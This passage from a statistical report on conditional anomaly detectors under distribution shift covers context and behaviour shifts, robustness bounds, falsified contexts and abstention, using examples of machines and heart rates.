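Betting has a smaller advantage over tracking the error rate if the operator accepts occasional false alarms. Prinster and colleagues also tested versions designed to average at least 20,000 records before a false alarm. The delays for betting were then 102, 156 and 143 records, compared with 111, 154 and 193 for the faster version of the comparison method.

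#### Finding the cause

The two monitors together suggest a cause. If only the context monitor raises an alarm, the mix of contexts has shifted and the weights have corrected for it. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, behaviour has probably changed. If both raise an alarm, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a context shift too extreme for the weights to correct, such as a shift towards contexts absent from the training data. The average results on the medical spending data matched all three diagnoses.

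The diagnosis can be wrong when context and behaviour change together. Suppose the person starts exercising much more in the same week they begin taking a beta-blocker. Both monitors may raise an alarm, and the rule would attribute the alarms to the extra exercise alone. A doctor could still detect the drug's effect by comparing resting heart rates from before and after that week, because both periods include plenty of rest.

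## What can a conditional detector not guarantee?

The betting monitor in the previous section took more than 100 records to detect a change in behaviour. During that delay, the detector compares each new observation with the old p(x | c), and its false-alarm rate depends on how much behaviour has changed, which past data cannot bound. Past data also cannot show what is normal in a new context, whether an unusual context is itself a fault, or whether someone has misreported the context. In each case, an extra assumption makes a weaker guarantee possible. As before, derivations and numbers without a named source are original, and the numerical examples are invented.

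### Contexts that never occurred in training

If a context c* is missing from the training data, the false-alarm rate there could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, as shown earlier. Normal observations in c* could cluster around any value, so a detector that guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α must flag every value with probability at most α. It therefore detects any anomaly in c* with probability at most α, which is no better than raising alarms at random with probability α.

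The smoothness assumption from earlier sections makes a useful guarantee possible. Suppose that p(x | c) changes by at most L in total variation distance for each unit of distance in c. In context c*, the detector reuses the rule of the nearest known context, which is at distance d and has a false-alarm rate of at most α. The earlier bound on drift then gives

false-alarm rate in c* ≤ α + Ld.

This assumption alone does not guarantee a smaller bound, because a share Ld of the probability of normal behaviour could shift from accepted values to flagged ones.

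In an earlier example, a machine's mean normal sound level rose by 0.01 standard deviations for each revolution per minute (rpm), which gives L = 0.004. Suppose the engineer has recordings up to 100 rpm and flags loud sounds at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If the sound keeps rising at the same pace, the actual false-alarm rate is 1.3 per cent at 110 rpm and 9 per cent at 200 rpm. The bound is 5 per cent at 110 rpm and 41 per cent at 200 rpm, and it has passed 100 per cent by 350 rpm.

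To keep the rate at 1 per cent, the engineer can aim for a rate of 1 per cent minus Ld at the nearest known context. This works only up to 2.5 rpm beyond the tested range, where Ld reaches 1 per cent. The engineer must also assume that L stays the same outside that range. If the machine resonates at 105 rpm, its sound could change abruptly there, and recordings at lower speeds might not show any sign of this.

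If the nearest context has few records, the engineer can combine several contexts. If each context at distance dᵢ gets weight vᵢ, and the weights sum to 1, then the weighted average distance Σ vᵢdᵢ replaces d in the bound. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a similar result from 2023, in which a weighted total variation distance bounds the loss of coverage when data are not exchangeable.

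### Changes in behaviour

If p(x | c) has moved by at most ε in total variation distance in a familiar context, the same bound applies, and the false-alarm rate there is at most α + ε. If this holds in every context, it also holds for any mix of them, so a simultaneous context shift does not change the bound.

The bound also limits how reliably an operator can detect a change in behaviour. If a test of one observation raises false alarms at a rate of α under the old behaviour, it raises alarms at a rate of at most α + ε under the new one. A small change therefore causes few extra false alarms but is also hard to detect from a single observation.

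Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, prove that the worst-case rate is exactly α + ε for a detector that flags high scores. Setting the detector to a rate of α − ε restores the guarantee, but only if ε is smaller than α. Otherwise the worst-case threshold rises above every possible score.

This restriction is severe at low false-alarm rates. If resting heart rate has a standard deviation of 8 beats per minute, a change of 0.2 beats per minute in the mean gives ε = 0.01. A detector with a false-alarm target of 1 per cent could not allow for any larger drift.

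#### Other ways to measure the change

Different assumptions about the change allow more useful thresholds. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) limits the change by an f-divergence, one of a family of measures based on the ratio of the new density to the old one. It proves that the worst-case threshold is an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores at a stricter level. That level depends on α, on which divergence is used and on how large it may be, but not on the data distribution.

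One example is the chi-squared divergence D, the average of (p′/p − 1)² over the old normal data, where p and p′ are the old and new densities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a detector with a false-alarm rate of a before the change has a rate of at most

a + √(D a(1 − a))

afterwards. The possible increase shrinks as a falls, whereas the increase allowed by total variation stays at ε.

Aolaritei and colleagues use the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, under which every value may move by up to a fixed amount and a share ρ of the values may move anywhere. To allow for this, the detector takes the threshold for a false-alarm rate of α − ρ and then moves it by that fixed amount.

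The table applies these assumptions to the person whose resting heart rate follows N(70, 8²) and whose beta-blocker lowers the mean to 65. The detector flags slow readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent before the drug. The allowed change is just large enough to include the drug's effect. The last column gives the power to detect a fault that lowers the original heart rate by 25 beats per minute.

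| Assumption about the change | Highest false-alarm rate with the old threshold | Threshold that guarantees 1% | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1% | 51.4 | 79% |
| Each reading moves by at most 5 | 4.5% | 46.4 | 57% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 0.48 | 7.9% | 41.7 | 34% |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.245 | 25.5% | None | 0 |

The drug raises the false-alarm rate to 4.5 per cent. The chi-squared threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 0.02 per cent on the old data. Setting a threshold for a rate that low with conformal p-values takes about 5,000 normal records from that context.

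An f-divergence of this type cannot describe a change that produces values with probability zero under the old behaviour, such as the idle sensor that drifted from exactly 0 to 0.001. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance can, but the analyst has to choose two numbers instead of one.

Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, try to reduce the effect of the change instead of allowing for the worst case. They weight the calibration data and train the model so that its scores have similar distributions before and after the change. On six data sets, this reduced the gap between actual and intended coverage to 3.2 percentage points. The prediction sets were 37 per cent smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. A 3.2-point gap may be tolerable when the target error rate is 10 per cent, but it could quadruple a false-alarm rate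 of 1 per cent.

#### How large a change to allow for

Cauchois and colleagues tested ordinary conformal prediction on new versions of the image data sets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, made by carefully repeating the original procedure. The error rate was 12 per cent instead of 5 on the new CIFAR-10 and 20 per cent instead of 10 on the new ImageNet. Their robust method covered the correct label more often, and its prediction sets were not much larger.

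Cauchois and colleagues chose the size of the allowed change by searching the original data for large groups of inputs with many errors, then making the threshold strict enough for those groups. In this report's terms, the groups differ in their mix of contexts but share the same p(x | c). The search therefore measures sensitivity to context shift, and using the result for a behaviour shift is an extrapolation. They call their method heuristic and say that choosing the right level of robustness is an open problem.

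Aolaritei and colleagues had the same difficulty with wildlife photographs from cameras in new positions. With suitable settings, their sets reached 90 per cent coverage while containing about 7 of the 182 possible classes. But they found these settings by measuring coverage on labelled photographs from the new cameras, which an operator would not usually have.

A statistical test that detects a shift doesn't necessarily show how much harm the shift does. In a COVID-19 case study, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that two standard tests detected a shift in every task but could not distinguish catastrophic losses of coverage from harmless shifts.

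Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, reduce the problem by treating the two kinds of shift separately. They estimate the context shift from the new contexts and correct for it with weights, then allow for the worst behaviour shift of a chosen size. In simulations with 50 context variables, a method that guarded against the worst combined shift often produced infinite prediction intervals, which would never let a detector raise an alarm. Ai and Ren's method came close to the intended coverage with finite intervals.

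Ai and Ren point out that the new contexts do not reveal the behaviour shift, because in their setting nobody has yet observed the outcome. An anomaly detector does observe x, but the new observations may include faults, so someone still has to decide which are normal before using them to estimate the shift.

A guarantee may hold even under a large change if the analyst knows what form the change could take. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends the approach of Gibbs and colleagues to functions of both context and observation. Its guarantee covers changes in p(c), p(x | c) or both, if the ratio of new to old densities belongs to a class chosen in advance.

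### Contexts that are themselves abnormal

Suppose a machine runs at a dangerous speed and makes the sound that is normal at that speed. Then p(x | c) is high, because it measures how likely the sound is at that speed, not whether the speed is acceptable.

More generally, suppose a fault changes the frequency of contexts to q(c) but leaves p(x | c) unchanged. If r(c) is the detector's false-alarm rate in context c, its power against this fault is

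Σ q(c) r(c).

This is also the overall false-alarm rate after a harmless context shift to q(c), because the data have the same distribution whether the shift is a fault or harmless. A detector with conditional validity therefore has power of at most α against any fault that affects only the context. Any detector with more power against such a fault must have a false-alarm rate above α when a harmless shift produces the same contexts.

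An operator who wants to detect abnormal contexts can test in two stages. The detector first flags the context c if it is in a set B of rare contexts, whose total frequency in normal data is at most α₁. If c is not in B, the detector tests x given c at a false-alarm rate of α₂. The overall false-alarm rate is then at most α₁ + α₂, so the operator can keep it at or below α by choosing α₁ + α₂ = α.

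Suppose the person from earlier spends 0.5 per cent of their time exercising at night. A detector with α₁ = α₂ = 0.5 per cent flags all this exercise and has an overall false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent. Because its heart-rate test is stricter, its power to detect a rise of 25 beats per minute at rest falls from 71 to 62 per cent.

The guarantee no longer holds when the mix of contexts changes. If Q(B) is the new frequency of the contexts in B, the false-alarm rate becomes

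Q(B) + [1 − Q(B)]α₂,

which can be anything up to 1. If the person starts working shifts and spends 20 per cent of their time exercising at night, the rate rises to about 20 per cent.

Running both tests on every record and reporting their alarms separately helps, because the test of x given c then keeps its false-alarm rate at or below α₂ in every context. Only the alarms about the context depend on how common each context is, and someone who knows about the new job can dismiss them.

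### Falsified contexts

So far, we have assumed that the reported context is correct. If someone can report any context they like, they can choose one in which the observation looks normal. The detector then raises an alarm only if the observation is abnormal in every context. This is the lowest-score strategy described earlier, except that the person reporting the context chooses it.

Suppose there are two contexts, and let β₁ and β₂ be the probabilities that the rules for contexts 1 and 2, respectively, flag an anomalous observation. An alarm now requires both rules to flag the observation, so the power is at most the smaller of β₁ and β₂. If a fault in context 1 produces observations that are normal for context 2, then β₂ is at most α, and so is the power, even if the rule for context 1 always flags the fault.

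Having more contexts to choose from can let someone get more anomalies accepted. Suppose anomalies are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each context accepts a separate range of width 10. The detector's power is 90 per cent if the context is correct, 80 per cent if someone can choose between two contexts, and zero if they can choose among ten that cover the whole range.

The remedy is a second source of information about the context. Suppose this source contradicts a false report with probability 1 − δ, whatever the observation, and contradicts a true report with probability η. If the detector also raises an alarm whenever the source contradicts the report, its power against falsely reported contexts is at least 1 − δ, and its false-alarm rate is at most α + η. With α = 1 per cent, δ = 5 per cent and η = 0.5 per cent, the power in the two-context example rises from at most 1 per cent to at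 least 95 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1.5 per cent.

This works only if the person reporting the context cannot control the second source. If they can make it agree with every false report, δ is 1 and the source adds nothing. A context inferred from x has a similar weakness, because anyone who can alter x can also alter the context. In the museum example of Wilkinghoff and colleagues, the system infers a person's identity from the camera image, then uses that identity, the museum's rules and whether the museum is open to infer whether the person may be there. A disguise could therefore change both the observation and the inferred identity, but not the time of day.

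### When to withhold judgement

A detector can also abstain and leave the decision to a person when the data do not support a verdict. In the machine example, an engineer who can tolerate a 3 per cent false-alarm rate could use the nearest-context rule up to 5 rpm beyond the tested range and have the detector abstain at higher speeds.

Whether a detector should abstain depends on the costs of errors and review. Let π be the probability that a record is anomalous, given everything known about it. Suppose a false alarm costs F, a missed anomaly costs M, and a review that always finds the right answer costs H. The expected cost is (1 − π)F for raising an alarm, πM for accepting the record, and H for abstaining and sending it to review. Abstaining has the lowest expected cost when H is less than both (1 − π)F and πM.

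For example, suppose an unnecessary shutdown costs 100, a missed fault costs 1,000 and an inspection costs 10. Abstaining is cheapest when π is between 1 and 90 per cent. In an unfamiliar context where 5 per cent of records are faults, accepting a record costs 50 on average and an alarm costs 95, so the inspection is worthwhile. If only 0.1 per cent are faults, accepting a record costs 1 on average, so abstaining would waste money even though the detector cannot judge the observation.

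#### Which guarantee remains

If the decision to abstain depends only on the context, the false-alarm rate stays at or below α in every context where the detector does not abstain. This may fail if the decision also depends on x. Suppose a detector abstains on the most typical half of normal observations. All the false alarms are in the other half, so abstaining doubles the false-alarm rate among the observations that remain. In general, abstaining on a share s of normal observations can raise the rate among the rest to α/(1 − s).

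*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) uses abstention when calibration and deployment contexts overlap too little for weighting to work. If deployment includes contexts that are rare or absent in the calibration data, a few calibration records can get extreme weights. The method therefore gives each new record a selection weight between 0 and 1, and chooses these weights together with the calibration weights so that the weighted calibration and deployment contexts match as closely as possible. It then discards new records with low selection weights and recalculates the calibration weights to match the new records that remain.

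In tests on predicting molecular properties, the method's gap between actual and intended coverage was less than half that of existing methods. The coverage guarantee is approximate and applies only to the records the method keeps.

The user also has to set a minimum average selection weight, which can force the method to include records from contexts with no calibration data. If the minimum is 80 per cent and 40 per cent of new records come from such contexts, those records must make up at least a quarter of the total selection weight, even if every other record gets a weight of 1.

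#### The cost of abstention

Abstention can also hide missed anomalies. Suppose a detector abstains in unfamiliar contexts, which contain 5 per cent of normal records and 40 per cent of faults, and catches 90 per cent of the faults it judges. If nobody reviews the records it abstains on, only 54 per cent of all faults are caught. An evaluation should therefore report the power over all faults and the share of records without a verdict.

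Reviewing the records on which the detector abstains restores the lost power but takes time. If the detector receives a million normal records a day and abstains on 5 per cent of them, it creates 50,000 reviews. Flagging 1 per cent of the rest would create only about 9,500 false alarms. If records without a verdict pass unchecked, anyone who can falsify the context can avoid detection by reporting an unfamiliar one.
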